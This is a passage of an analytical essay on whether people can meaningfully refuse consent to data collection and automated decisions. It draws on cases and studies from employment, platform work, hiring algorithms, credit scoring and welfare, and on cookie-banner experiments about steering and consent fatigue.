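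Dubal's second objection is that knowing the rules may not help. Under older methods of management, a worker could learn the quota, meet it and keep the job. Software often ranks workers against each other and may keep changing their targets. Leaked Amazon documents, for example, indicated that the company dismissed warehouse workers when automated systems placed their productivity in the bottom 25%. However hard everyone works, a quarter of them will be in that group. Even a worker who fully understood this could not know what agreeing to the system would lead to, because that depends on how fast the others work.

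### What the Uber and Ola drivers won

Dubal tests these objections against lawsuits that drivers won under the GDPR. The lawsuits grew out of an earlier dispute over whether Uber drivers in Britain were self-employed. Uber argued that James Farrar, one of the drivers who sued, was free to run his own business, and showed that he had declined 60% of the rides it sent him in a week when he worked 91 hours. Farrar then found an Uber document from when he started, which treated 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour as productive, far fewer than he had completed. He concluded that drivers needed their own data, and founded Worker Info Exchange to help them get it.

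Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union supported two cases in the Netherlands. Three drivers dismissed by the ride-hailing company Ola asked for the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on them, and for the logic it used to allocate work. Eight Uber drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set the pay for each trip. Both companies said some of this information was a trade secret.

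In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. It held that Ola's scores and allocation of journeys were automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, and that human oversight must be more than symbolic. Ola had to tell drivers its main criteria and the part each played, in enough detail for them to check the results. The court also ordered Uber to explain its systems for pay and work allocation, and rejected its claim that secrecy outweighed the effect on drivers.

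The drivers gained much less in practice. Ola listed the factors it used, including past cancellations, distance from the customer, the fraud score and the car's maintenance history, but did not say how much each one counted. By then, nearly three years after the drivers' requests, Ola had changed its rules. When Dubal's essay appeared in January 2025, Uber had still not given the drivers adequate information and had paid them a high penalty instead. Drivers continued to report arbitrary suspensions and different pay for the same work.

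Dubal takes this as evidence that transparency is not enough. Ola's case supports the claim well, because the company disclosed information that drivers could not use. Uber's case is at least as good evidence that the court's order was too weak, since nobody learned what drivers would have done with a full explanation. The cases still showed how closely the companies control their drivers, which helps drivers argue that they are employees. Requests for data have also helped some drivers get their jobs back.

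A later case went further because it concerned a prohibition. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers with low ratings and drivers it suspected of fraud, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Most of these drivers would have had no chance to object first. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, saying Uber had removed drivers "without warning".

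The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. The case somewhat supports Dubal's preference for banning harmful practices outright, such as letting software set wages or dismiss people. It also counts slightly against Dubal's criticism of the GDPR, because the ban Uber broke is in the GDPR.

### What employers can do without consent

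A sceptic can reply that employers lose little when the law stops accepting their workers' consent. The Greek authority told the PwC company to find a proper legal basis for using its employees' data, not to stop using it. Employees got a more accurate explanation, but their employer kept the same files. If their consent had been valid, any of them could have stopped the processing of their data by withdrawing it. Without consent as the legal basis, they lose that veto even formally.

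But a veto protects workers very little if they are afraid to use it, and the other legal bases put more of the burden of justification on the employer. A call centre that relies on legitimate interests might have to explain why a supervisor could not listen to a sample of calls instead. Frank Hendrickx, another speaker at the Bocconi seminar, thinks the GDPR's principle of data minimisation is especially useful to workers because it pushes employers to collect less data from the start. A regulator can also challenge an employer's reasons without waiting for a worker to refuse.

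The employer still makes the first assessment, though, and often nobody else looks at it until someone complains. Workers may object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But a worker who objects becomes visible to the employer, just as one who refuses consent does. Dubal adds that weighing an employer's interests against a worker's privacy leaves out the worker's interest in steady pay. A system could use very little data and still make someone's income unpredictable.

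The Digital Omnibus's proposed Article 88c on AI could also make this ground easier to use. David Mangan, who opened the discussion at Bocconi, asked whether an employer could use that article to train an AI system on what its employees say. If the article passes in this form, employers who can no longer rely on workers' consent would find it easier to justify monitoring without it.

Employers have fewer alternatives to consent when they want sensitive data. The GDPR generally forbids using fingerprints or face scans to identify people, and its exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. Dutch law has an exception for scans that are necessary for authentication or security. The shoe retailer Manfield relied on it in 2019 after an employee refused to use a fingerprint scanner on the till. An Amsterdam court ruled that the employee did not have to use the scanner, because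 Manfield had not properly considered alternatives such as passes or codes and so had not shown the scans were necessary. Illinois law, by contrast, lets employers make a signed release a condition of the job.

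## What refusing costs in work, platform work, credit and welfare

Illinois lets employers require signed consent, while European regulators think most workers cannot safely refuse it. These positions rest partly on different assumptions about what happens to people who refuse. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and news reports, which overrepresent refusals that ended badly because people don't sue when they refuse without trouble. Such cases can prove that people sometimes lose a job or a benefit for refusing, but not how often.

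Many deployers do not rely on consent. A private employer in the United States generally needs no legal basis to use its workers' data. In Europe, employers, platforms and lenders mostly rely on contracts or legitimate interests, and public bodies on their tasks in the public interest. People may still be asked to sign a consent form, but the consequences of refusing depend more on the organisation's rules than on the form.

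### Workers who objected to cameras

According to her lawsuit, Glennis Von Sander-Timinski had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions in New Jersey since 2018, with good reviews. In August 2026 the company told her it would use Sentinel AI, software that photographs a worker through the webcam about every three minutes, or 160 times a day. She feared the pressure would trigger her lupus, and her doctor asked the company to monitor her less often. The company told her to accept the photographs, come to the office every day or lose her job. The office was a six-hour round trip away, and the company dismissed her on 8 September. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports these claims, which are so far only allegations.

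On this account, how much a worker lost by refusing depended on where they lived. A colleague ten minutes from the office could have turned down the photographs with little consequence. An employer that reported only how many staff accepted would hide that difference.

Her lawyers base the claim on New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination rather than on a lack of consent, arguing that the company failed to make a reasonable accommodation for her. A British worker won on similar grounds. *Remote worker with anxiety wins discrimination case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Croydon tribunal found Holiday Extras had discriminated against an employee with anxiety, ADHD and autism, who worked from home, by not allowing her to switch her camera off.

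A worker who refused on religious grounds has also won compensation. When CONSOL Energy, an American mining company, introduced a hand scanner to record attendance, Beverly Butcher, a miner of nearly forty years' service, objected to it as an evangelical Christian. The company would not exempt him, and he retired. Yet it had let two workers with injured hands type their staff numbers on a keypad, at no extra cost, so they could avoid the scanner without penalty. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an award to Butcher of more than $586,000.

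A Dutch court protected a worker who had no such special ground. Chetu, a Florida software company, told a telemarketer in the Netherlands to keep a webcam on throughout the working day while sharing their screen. The worker refused, and Chetu dismissed them for "Refusal to work; insubordination". In 2022 the court ruled that the constant filming violated the worker's right to private life and awarded them about €75,000. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, Chetu did not appear in the case and said it had never received the court papers, having closed its Dutch branch that April. The judge therefore heard only the worker's side.

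These workers could all point to a protected reason or a strong privacy law. An American who is healthy, has no religious objection and does not want an employer photographing their home would usually have neither, so the employer could decide what happens if they refuse.

### Workers who signed and workers nobody asked

In 2021 Amazon required its delivery drivers in the United States to sign a biometric consent form, the news site Motherboard reported. The form let the company photograph drivers with cameras in the vans and create biometric information from the photographs. Drivers who refused could no longer deliver Amazon's packages. Small contractors employed the drivers, but Amazon set the condition, so a driver could not avoid it by moving to another contractor.

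Other workers are never asked for consent. In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, about software that monitors and manages workers. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the coalition drew on the experiences of 25 workers in industries including health care, warehousing and software engineering. It found that employers often collected data on workers without their knowledge or consent, sometimes outside working hours. Workers cannot refuse a tool they don't know about, so an employer could truthfully report that nobody had objected to it.

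The 25 accounts show some of what happens after a dispute, but they cannot show how common a practice is, and the coalition wants stricter rules. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations involved, told Lansing that some workers in the report had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to.

It can also be hard to tell why someone was dismissed. The pharmacist Lannie Duong told the Associated Press that her employer counted the minutes she spent with each patient and questioned her about them in evaluations. She went on medical leave, volunteered to help organise a union and spoke up about her concerns. Her employer ended her job after the leave, according to *As workplace surveillance grows* (ABC News, 2026). The reason could have been her objections, her leave, her organising or something else. An employer that wanted to punish a refusal could easily leave the reason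 just as unclear.

In the same story, however, Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, said that many employers use monitoring tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them. Negrón added that the workers with the least power tend to be the first to face the more intrusive tools.

In a survey by the California Labor Lab, Californians with a high-school education or less were about twice as likely as those with graduate degrees to have their work speed monitored. They were also more likely to fear losing their jobs, though the gap was slightly smaller. So the workers whom employers monitor most closely also tend to worry most about dismissal, though the survey does not show that monitoring caused the worry.

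Even workers who can safely refuse monitoring software may not know what they would be agreeing to. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* describes an investigation of nine widely used monitoring platforms. ABC News reported that some common programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other data to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Workers who accept such a program to keep their jobs therefore give up more information than the consent form suggests.

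### Whether another employer is an alternative

A job applicant who refuses one employer's software loses less if other employers do not use it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the best evidence on how many employers share the same screening system. They obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other firms. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people sent 4.2 million applications through it to 156 employers.

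Applicants assessed by pymetrics play up to 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random players in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers received about 2,400 applications for each position, so recruiters were unlikely to look at applications that were not recommended.

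Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions were turned down for all four. If each position had turned down 41.8% of its applicants independently of the others, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were turned down for all ten, which is also more than chance would predict. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly once carries that result to the next employer. The team also found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few applicants were assessed by the same model twice.

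Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Some of those companies probably used software and others did not. The share of applicants rejected by every company was about what one would expect if each had decided independently.

The team also tested whether people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere they applied had any chance elsewhere. They ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But few people apply for hundreds of jobs. To reduce the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, an applicant would have to apply for about 25 positions similar to those they had already tried, compared with 10 if the models made independent decisions.

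Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or how recruiters used the recommendations. They studied one vendor with an unusual method, and the results may not apply to software that reads CVs. They also measured rejection rather than refusal. Because they removed applications without a score, their data would not include anyone who closed the page when the games appeared.

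*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) responds to the worry that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Employers that rank applicants identically still have posts to fill. Once one firm has hired its top-ranked applicants, the next has to choose from those who remain. In the paper's example, only the bottom 10% of the ranking end up without work. This argument fails if every firm hires exactly those who pass a fixed mark. Pymetrics does use a fixed mark, but passing it only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter.

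Applicants who refuse to be scored have no place on a ranked list, so they cannot move up as others find jobs, as someone with a low score might. Their prospects depend on how many employers insist on scoring. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used a single vendor, HireVue. Some of these employers may offer an alternative, as PSG did in the Philippines with a human interviewer, so the figures are an upper limit on the share of employers that refusing would rule out.

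Some applicants have good reason to refuse. For about 11% of positions, pymetrics' models passed Black applicants at a rate low enough to justify an investigation under American discrimination guidelines. The company had tried to remove such differences and found none when it pooled all its clients' applicants, so an applicant who read that result would not have learned of a difference in a particular job.

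### Terms and identity checks on platforms

Drivers and couriers usually agree by accepting a contract on a screen. In Europe, the platform can claim that it needs their data to carry out the contract. It has little reason to ask for consent, since Recital 39 discourages relying on it. Workers still have to accept the terms before they can go online.

In 2013 and 2014, Uber's app required American drivers to accept new agreements before they could continue using it. The agreements included a clause sending disputes to private arbitration instead of the courts. Drivers could reject that clause and keep driving if they told Uber within 30 days, which under the 2013 agreement they had to do in person or by overnight courier. Some drivers argued that this right was an illusion, but in *Mohamed v. Uber* (2016) a federal appeals court disagreed, partly because some drivers had opted out and Uber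 had respected their choice. Those drivers paid at most a courier's fee, but they would have lost access to the app if they had refused the whole agreement.

Platforms have less reason to make identity checks optional, because a check protects customers only if everyone takes it. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier for Uber Eats in England, sent the selfies that the app asked for, but it failed to match them to his account, and in 2021 the company removed him. Manjang, who is Black, brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator, and Uber settled it in 2024. Cooperating did not protect him from the loss that refusing would have caused, since a courier who refused to take a selfie could not go online.

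Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, argues that people who want to keep their data from AI companies face a false choice. They can turn off location tracking on a social network, but a ride-hailing app keeps it on. They can give up their smartphones, but may lose touch with their community. The essay contains no data and is mainly about app users and research volunteers. Its argument is stronger for a ride-hailing driver, who would also lose income by opting out.

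In the ride-hailing example, asking for the driver's location can also be defended, since no app can send a driver to a nearby passenger without knowing where the driver is. Like the steroid test in Dougherty's example, this request protects something the job depends on. A face scan is harder to defend on this ground, because a platform could check identity in other ways, such as having a person compare documents.

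How much a worker loses also depends on their other income. Losing the app might cost a Saturday driver some spare money and a full-time driver the rent, although both saw the same consent screen. The Uber drivers' cases and the Manjang case show what a platform did to people's access, but not what happened to their earnings afterwards.

### Credit scores and bank data

Lenders often don't ask borrowers for consent to share their data, so borrowers have no consent to refuse. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. Before the GDPR, German banks usually asked customers to sign a clause agreeing to the exchange of data with SCHUFA. They now mostly give customers a notice and rely on the contract and legitimate interests as the legal basis.

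After a bank turned down a borrower, the borrower asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret and said that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. Otherwise a borrower might get no explanation, since the agency would say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

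Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of Article 22's exceptions, such as explicit consent, which a borrower could in theory refuse. But EU law also requires lenders to assess whether borrowers can repay, so someone who refused every kind of assessment would not get a loan. Realistically, borrowers can choose only which data to hand over.

In 2020 SCHUFA tested a service called CheckNow with the phone company Telefónica Deutschland. It offered customers who had failed a credit check a second chance if they let SCHUFA look at their bank account. Customers who refused remained without a contract. By the statistical baseline this was an offer, because refusing left them no worse off than if they had never been asked. But critics objected that people in financial trouble would feel forced to reveal everything they spent, and the test ended.

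The economist Rachel Nam studied applications to a large German online lender that let people choose whether to share their bank data. Nam found that sharing raised an applicant's chance of approval and lowered the interest rate. The increase in approvals was largest for people with low credit scores. Riskier borrowers were also more likely to share, so the people who refused were not the riskiest applicants.

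In Nam's results, applicants who kept their data private did worse than similar applicants who shared it, but they may have received the same terms the lender offered before it introduced the option to share. If so, they missed out on a gain by refusing, as did the customers who refused in the CheckNow test.

The economists Zhiguo He, Jing Huang and Jidong Zhou have modelled a market in which borrowers decide whether to share their bank data, and lenders may treat those who refuse as poor credit risks. Under some conditions, being able to share data leaves all borrowers worse off than before, including those who refuse. Whether the model's result applies to a particular market depends on how lenders there treat people who do not share.

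### Welfare and the public interest

A welfare agency can withhold something that a claimant is legally entitled to and cannot get anywhere else. In *Artificial intelligence and consent*, Varon and Peña (2021) examined anti-poverty programmes in Latin America and found that governments sought consent in ways that left poor people little chance to refuse.

Colombia's SISBÉN uses surveys to classify people and decide who may receive social benefits. Respondents must let the government combine their answers with other databases or risk losing those benefits. In Chile, Alerta Niñez uses data about children to estimate which of them are at risk of having their rights violated. Families must sign a letter of acceptance to receive the programme's benefits, without clear information about how the government will use their data.

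Chilean families can refuse in writing, but the official sample letter has them declare that they decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". The wording imposes no penalty, but it makes parents state on record that they turned down help for their child. Since the system is used to identify children at risk, some parents may fear that the letter will count against them, the kind of unstated threat Dougherty describes.

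Varon and Peña rely on the Chilean government's guidance and on López's study of SISBÉN. These sources are good evidence of what the rules demand, but they do not show how many families refused or whether officials carried out the threat.

Varon and Peña conclude that consent should not count as valid where people have no power to say no, but they do not think dropping consent would solve the problem. Many data protection laws let a government use personal data without consent for a task in the public interest, which gives welfare claimants no chance to refuse. Varon and Peña object that officials define the public interest without involving the people affected, and they doubt that a system that automates old inequalities serves it.

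In the Argentine province of Salta, the government and Microsoft built a system to predict teenage pregnancy. The governor said it could identify, five or six years ahead, a girl who was "86% predestined" to become pregnant. Critics pointed to statistical errors and unsuitable data. A family that handed over its details to get help could hardly have foreseen such a use.

A more recent and better documented case comes from Ireland, where people who claim welfare payments have to register their identity. The Department of Social Protection runs face-matching software on their photographs to catch people who register twice. It relied on social welfare legislation, not on consent. In 2017 the *Irish Times* reported that the department had stopped the state pension of a woman in her seventies who would not register, and that she had lost about €13,000 by then.

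In June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission found that the department had not identified a valid legal basis for collecting this biometric data. It fined the department €550,000 and ordered it to stop within nine months unless it could find one. The pensioner had faced a heavy penalty for refusing something the state had not shown it could lawfully demand of anyone. Her refusal alone could not establish that, but the regulator could examine the system on behalf of everyone in it, including claimants who had registered without complaint.

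Public bodies can make refusal easy. In early 2022, after protests over its plan to make taxpayers scan their faces to use online accounts, the US Internal Revenue Service let them prove their identity in a live video interview instead. People who disliked face recognition could then keep the same accounts. A welfare agency could offer claimants a similar choice, though those without a computer would also need an office to visit.

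### Comparing refusers with people who agreed

The dispute about what people lose by refusing would be much easier to settle if researchers followed people who refused and compared them with similar people who agreed. As Nam's borrowers show, they would also need a group that nobody had asked, because a gap between people who share their data and those who don't could mean either that sharing brings a reward or that refusing brings a penalty.

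| Setting | Whom to compare | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Staff who refused monitoring, staff who accepted it, and staff at sites without it | Dismissals, pay, promotion, shifts and sick leave |
| Platform work | Workers who declined an optional check, workers who took it, and workers who never saw it | Suspensions, jobs offered and hourly earnings |
| Credit | Applicants who kept bank data private, applicants who shared it, and applicants to the same lender before it asked | Approval, interest rate and later default |
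| Welfare | Claimants who chose another proof of identity, claimants who took the AI check, and claimants in areas without it | Payments stopped, and the wait for a first payment |

People who refuse are unlikely to be typical. An engineer with other job offers can refuse more safely, and may do well afterwards for reasons unrelated to the refusal. Someone who refuses because of an illness may do badly even under a generous employer. To measure the effect of refusing, researchers would have to compare people who refused with people who consented and had similar pay, length of service and performance before the request. They would also have to follow both groups for at least a year, because an employer might wait for the next round of redundancies to act on a refusal.

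Random assignment would deal with these differences better. Suppose a call-centre company introduces voice scoring at twenty sites and lets staff opt out everywhere. At ten randomly chosen sites, managers see who has opted out. At the other ten, an outside body keeps the list and managers receive only team averages. If 3% of workers opt out at the first ten sites and 30% at the others, about a quarter of workers at the first ten accepted the software only because managers would see if they refused.

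The comparison should include harm to people who agree. Tech Times UK reports that the American Psychological Association found in 2023 that 56% of workers whose employers monitored them typically felt tense or stressed at work. A Canadian study of 3,508 workers linked the feeling of being watched to greater distress through added job pressure and loss of autonomy. Both studies found associations and did not prove that monitoring was the cause. If monitoring does make people ill, refusers could look better off than colleagues who agreed, even while their employer penalised them. The penalty would show up only when refusers were compared with workers who had never been asked.

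Deployers and their vendors hold most of the records needed to measure how refusing affects people. Bommasani and colleagues got their data under an agreement that gave the vendor, pymetrics, no power to edit or veto the research. They fear that publishing their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Such a law would need to cover records of people who refused or dropped out as well as those who received a score.

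The results could count against either side. If matched refusers kept their jobs, pay and prospects, European regulators would have less reason to say that employees can almost never consent freely. If they did worse than colleagues at sites where nobody was asked to consent, an employer subject to the GDPR could hardly claim that its staff could refuse without detriment. If refusers came to no harm but far more people refused when managers could not see who had refused, workers would have feared a penalty that the employer never imposed. The employer would have to convince them that refusing was safe before it could rely on their consent.

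## What studies of repeated consent requests show

Even when people can refuse without losing anything, they may agree without thinking. Critics of consent blame the number of requests, arguing that someone who clicks "accept" dozens of times a week no longer means anything by it. Most of the evidence comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask whether a website may store small files in the visitor's browser. Websites need some of these files to work, for example to remember a shopping cart, while advertising companies use others to track people across sites.

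Even people who aren't tired of cookie banners may accept carelessly, because they never read notices or because the website makes "accept" easier to find than "reject". Both can happen with the first request a person sees, so asking less often would not necessarily help. To show consent fatigue, researchers have to find that people who face the same design answer less carefully after more requests.

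### Agreeing without reading

*Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025) collects evidence that people do not read what they agree to. In one experiment, 98% of participants accepted invented terms that required them to give up their firstborn child. In a 2014 survey, 52% of Americans wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy would not share their data. Another study estimated that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours, or about forty minutes a day.

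The 244-hour estimate gives people a good reason not to start reading policies. Neither the estimate nor the firstborn experiment shows that people once read them and gave up. But if people don't read the terms, their consent may be uninformed even if companies rarely ask for it.

People can know roughly what a button does without reading the text above it. In the American experiment described next, fewer than 4% of participants were unsure what cookies do, and most could name a benefit and a drawback of sharing data. Participants were much less sure what happens when someone closes a banner without answering.

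### A week of randomised banners

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) tested steering and fatigue in people's own browsers. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 563 of them. Participants installed a Chrome extension that showed the researchers' own consent banner when they first visited a site. Where it could, the extension passed their answer on to the website, so the choice had a real effect.

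Participants first visited 20 sites the researchers had picked, then browsed as usual for a week. For each new site, the extension chose one of six banner designs at random. The neutral design had buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting all cookies and opening the settings, with none highlighted. Participants could also close any banner by clicking an X.

With the neutral design, participants accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the chosen sites and 61% in ordinary browsing, and 31% of participants gave different answers on different sites. Those who accepted gave plausible reasons: 39% said they trusted the website, 22% said it was easier, and 18% wanted the site to work properly. So a high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped thinking, because many may not mind.

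On the chosen sites, hiding the "reject" button behind the settings menu cut the share of banners that people rejected by 17.8 percentage points, from 24% to about 6%. The share where people accepted all cookies rose by 8.3 points, the share where they accepted some rose by 5.6, and the share where they closed the banner rose by 3.9. In ordinary browsing, rejections fell by 9.4 points, from 14% to about 5%. Moving the "accept" button to the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and making it brighter than the others added almost nothing.

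Closing the banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. It made up 22% of responses to the neutral design, compared with 8% on the chosen sites. Most American websites treat closing as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants thought it meant rejection. Only 21.7% thought it meant acceptance, and the rest were unsure. If people with different beliefs closed banners equally often, about one in nine neutral banners would have led to tracking that the person thought they had refused.

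These people misunderstood the default, and European law partly protects them. The CJEU has held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to cookies. Regulators still disagree about what closing a banner means. According to Farronato and colleagues, those in France and Luxembourg treat it as a refusal, while those in Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision.

### Banners every 10 or every 60 minutes

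To test for fatigue, Farronato and colleagues also varied how often banners appeared during the week of ordinary browsing. One group saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other at most once every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%.

The two groups made nearly the same choices. Their rates of closing banners differed by 0.3 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The test could not have detected a small effect, since the data would also fit a true difference of about six points in either direction. The researchers say that the gap between 30% and 53% may have been too narrow, and that a group with a banner on every site might have behaved differently. Both groups had also answered about 20 banners before the week began.

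Participants did pay less attention as the week went on. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the share of banners people closed rose by about two percentage points a day, or 14 points over the week, and the 2025 version reports the same rise. The researchers think participants were probably losing interest in the study, because the group that saw more banners did not close a larger share of them.

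One of the researchers' checks is more consistent with fatigue. In the 2025 version, they compared each participant's later choices with the same person's earlier ones, taking account of how many sites the person had already visited. The rate at which people closed banners rose by 2.3 points for every ten further sites, while the number of days in the study made no detectable difference. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could the order in which people browse. People probably visit their usual sites first and unfamiliar ones later, and participants closed banners less often on sites they already knew. The researchers did not randomise that order, so the comparison of the 10-minute and 60-minute groups is better evidence. It suggests that a few more banners over one week change people's answers little, if at all.

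Americans may also be poor subjects for studying long-term fatigue. Most see fewer banners than Europeans do, because no federal law requires websites to ask for consent. Europeans have lived with banners for years and may have formed their habits long before any experiment began.

### Habit in the French experiment

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues worked with France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (2024). In autumn 2022 they asked 3,947 people in France to look up product details on three shopping websites. The researchers had built the sites but told participants they were real. Each participant saw one of six banner designs on the first two sites and a neutral banner on the third, to test whether the earlier design still affected their consent decisions.

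| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or customised on the first site | Refused or customised on the third site (neutral banner) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| "Decline" hidden behind another screen | 4% | 10% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Buttons that mention being tracked | 47% | 36% |
| Traffic-light colours | 38% | 27% |

The sixth design highlighted "accept" and made no difference. Bielova and colleagues suggest that people were already so used to accepting that the extra emphasis could not change much. When they asked people why they had accepted, half said out of habit.

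People who saw the neutral design three times refused about as often at the end as at the beginning, so three requests did not wear them down. But people who had twice seen a banner with "decline" hidden were only about half as likely as the others to refuse on the third site, where both buttons were in plain view. Steering may therefore do more damage when requests are frequent, because each badly designed banner also influences the answer to the next one. The experiment took about seven minutes, which is too short to show how long this influence lasts.

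Repetition could also build a habit of refusing. People who first saw banners that made refusing more prominent continued to refuse more often afterwards. So a regulator could weaken a habit of accepting by improving the banners, without reducing their number.

It is harder to say which design best showed what people wanted. In a survey at the end, 31% said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, yet only 17% had refused or customised on the neutral banner. Bielova and colleagues conclude that neutral banners may not be enough. However, the buttons that produced the most refusals read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", and this wording may have pushed people to refuse as well as informed them. People who saw these buttons were also less likely to think the banner had presented the choices with their interests in mind. Survey answers can overstate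 concern because participants may say what they think researchers want to hear.

The two experiments give much stronger evidence for steering than for fatigue. Hiding the refusal button cut refusals by about two-thirds or more in both countries. Hiding the button can be unlawful in France, where the CNIL has fined companies for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept.

### Six and a half minutes a week

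Repeated requests also take up time, even if people answer the last one as carefully as the first. Farronato and colleagues found that, in ordinary browsing, participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner and visited about 53 different websites a week. If every site showed a banner, a person would spend 53 × 7.34 = 389 seconds a week on banners, or about six and a half minutes. At $36 an hour, the average American wage, that time is worth $3.89, which the researchers round to $4. In their 2024 version, they put the weekly cost at $5.73, mainly because they counted 77.5 sites a week.

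This calculation assumes that people see a new banner on every site they visit each week. Someone who visits the same sites each week would see fewer banners if those sites remembered the answer. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for most people, and would be accurate only if sites forgot every choice or people kept visiting new ones.

Farronato and colleagues then used the choices in the experiment to estimate how much people would gain from different rules, compared with the usual American arrangement, in which "reject" is hidden and closing the banner counts as acceptance. They assigned a monetary value to people's time and to how much they like or dislike tracking. The last column covers the 18% of users who disliked tracking most.

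| Rule | Average weekly gain per person | Weekly gain for people who most dislike tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Clear banner, closing counts as refusal | $0.55 | $3.54 |
| Clear banner, closing counts as acceptance and everyone knows it | $0.86 | $3.23 |
| No banners, all cookies accepted | $3.78 | $3.00 |
| No banners, all optional cookies rejected | $2.95 | $7.66 |
| One choice in the browser that covers every site | $4.60 | $7.66 |

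By this estimate, people would gain far more from removing banners than from improving them. Even rejecting optional cookies for everyone, including those who wanted them, did better on average than the best banner because it saved time. A well-designed banner would match the single browser choice only if people could answer it in 0.64 seconds.

The browser setting looks this good partly because of the model's assumptions. Farronato and colleagues assumed that nobody would design the setting to steer people, and that everyone would make a choice instead of closing the window. A browser company that earns money from advertising might well hide the refusal option, as many websites do. The model also leaves out the effects of one person's data on other people. In the 2024 version, Farronato and colleagues thought a single choice was unlikely to reflect how differently people treat different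 sites. They changed their minds after estimating that even people who choose site by site would gain more from the time saved than they would lose by giving up separate answers.

In the American study, 62.4% said they would prefer a tool that answered every banner for them, and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site. In the French study, 62% said they would be willing to use such a tool.

### Proposals to reduce the number of banners

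Klonick wants lawmakers to abolish the requirement for cookie banners. Klonick argues that clicking on a banner is an empty ritual, and that banners no longer address the main threat, since companies can now recognise people by the characteristics of their devices without storing a cookie. Banners also let governments and companies claim that they have dealt with privacy, which makes stronger rules less likely. Klonick instead suggests browser signals that websites must obey, bans on some forms of targeted advertising, and a duty for companies to act in their users' interests.

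The two experiments support only part of this argument. Many people do accept out of habit, but some people in the American study gave different answers to sites they trusted and sites they did not, which they would not do if consent were an empty ritual. Klonick also accepts that banners made people aware of tracking they had known nothing about. The claim that banners prevent better laws is hard to test, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them.

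Do Not Track, an early browser signal, relied on websites to comply voluntarily, and it failed. Its successor, the Global Privacy Control, lets people set their browser to tell every site not to sell or share their data. Several American states now require companies to respect it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something similar in the Digital Omnibus. It would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR as Article 88a, and a new Article 88b would have required websites to obey the choices people make in their browsers. In June 2026 the EU governments moved to delete Article 88b after intensive lobbying, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners", Dachwitz 2026). Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that in September, 19 digital-rights groups wrote to the EU institutions to defend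 the Commission's proposal, calling it the only real simplification in the package.

The governments did not restore it. The position they agreed on 21 October drops both articles, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Websites would still need consent for most cookies, but not for six listed purposes, such as counting visitors or measuring advertisements based only on the page someone is reading. A site would also have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again.

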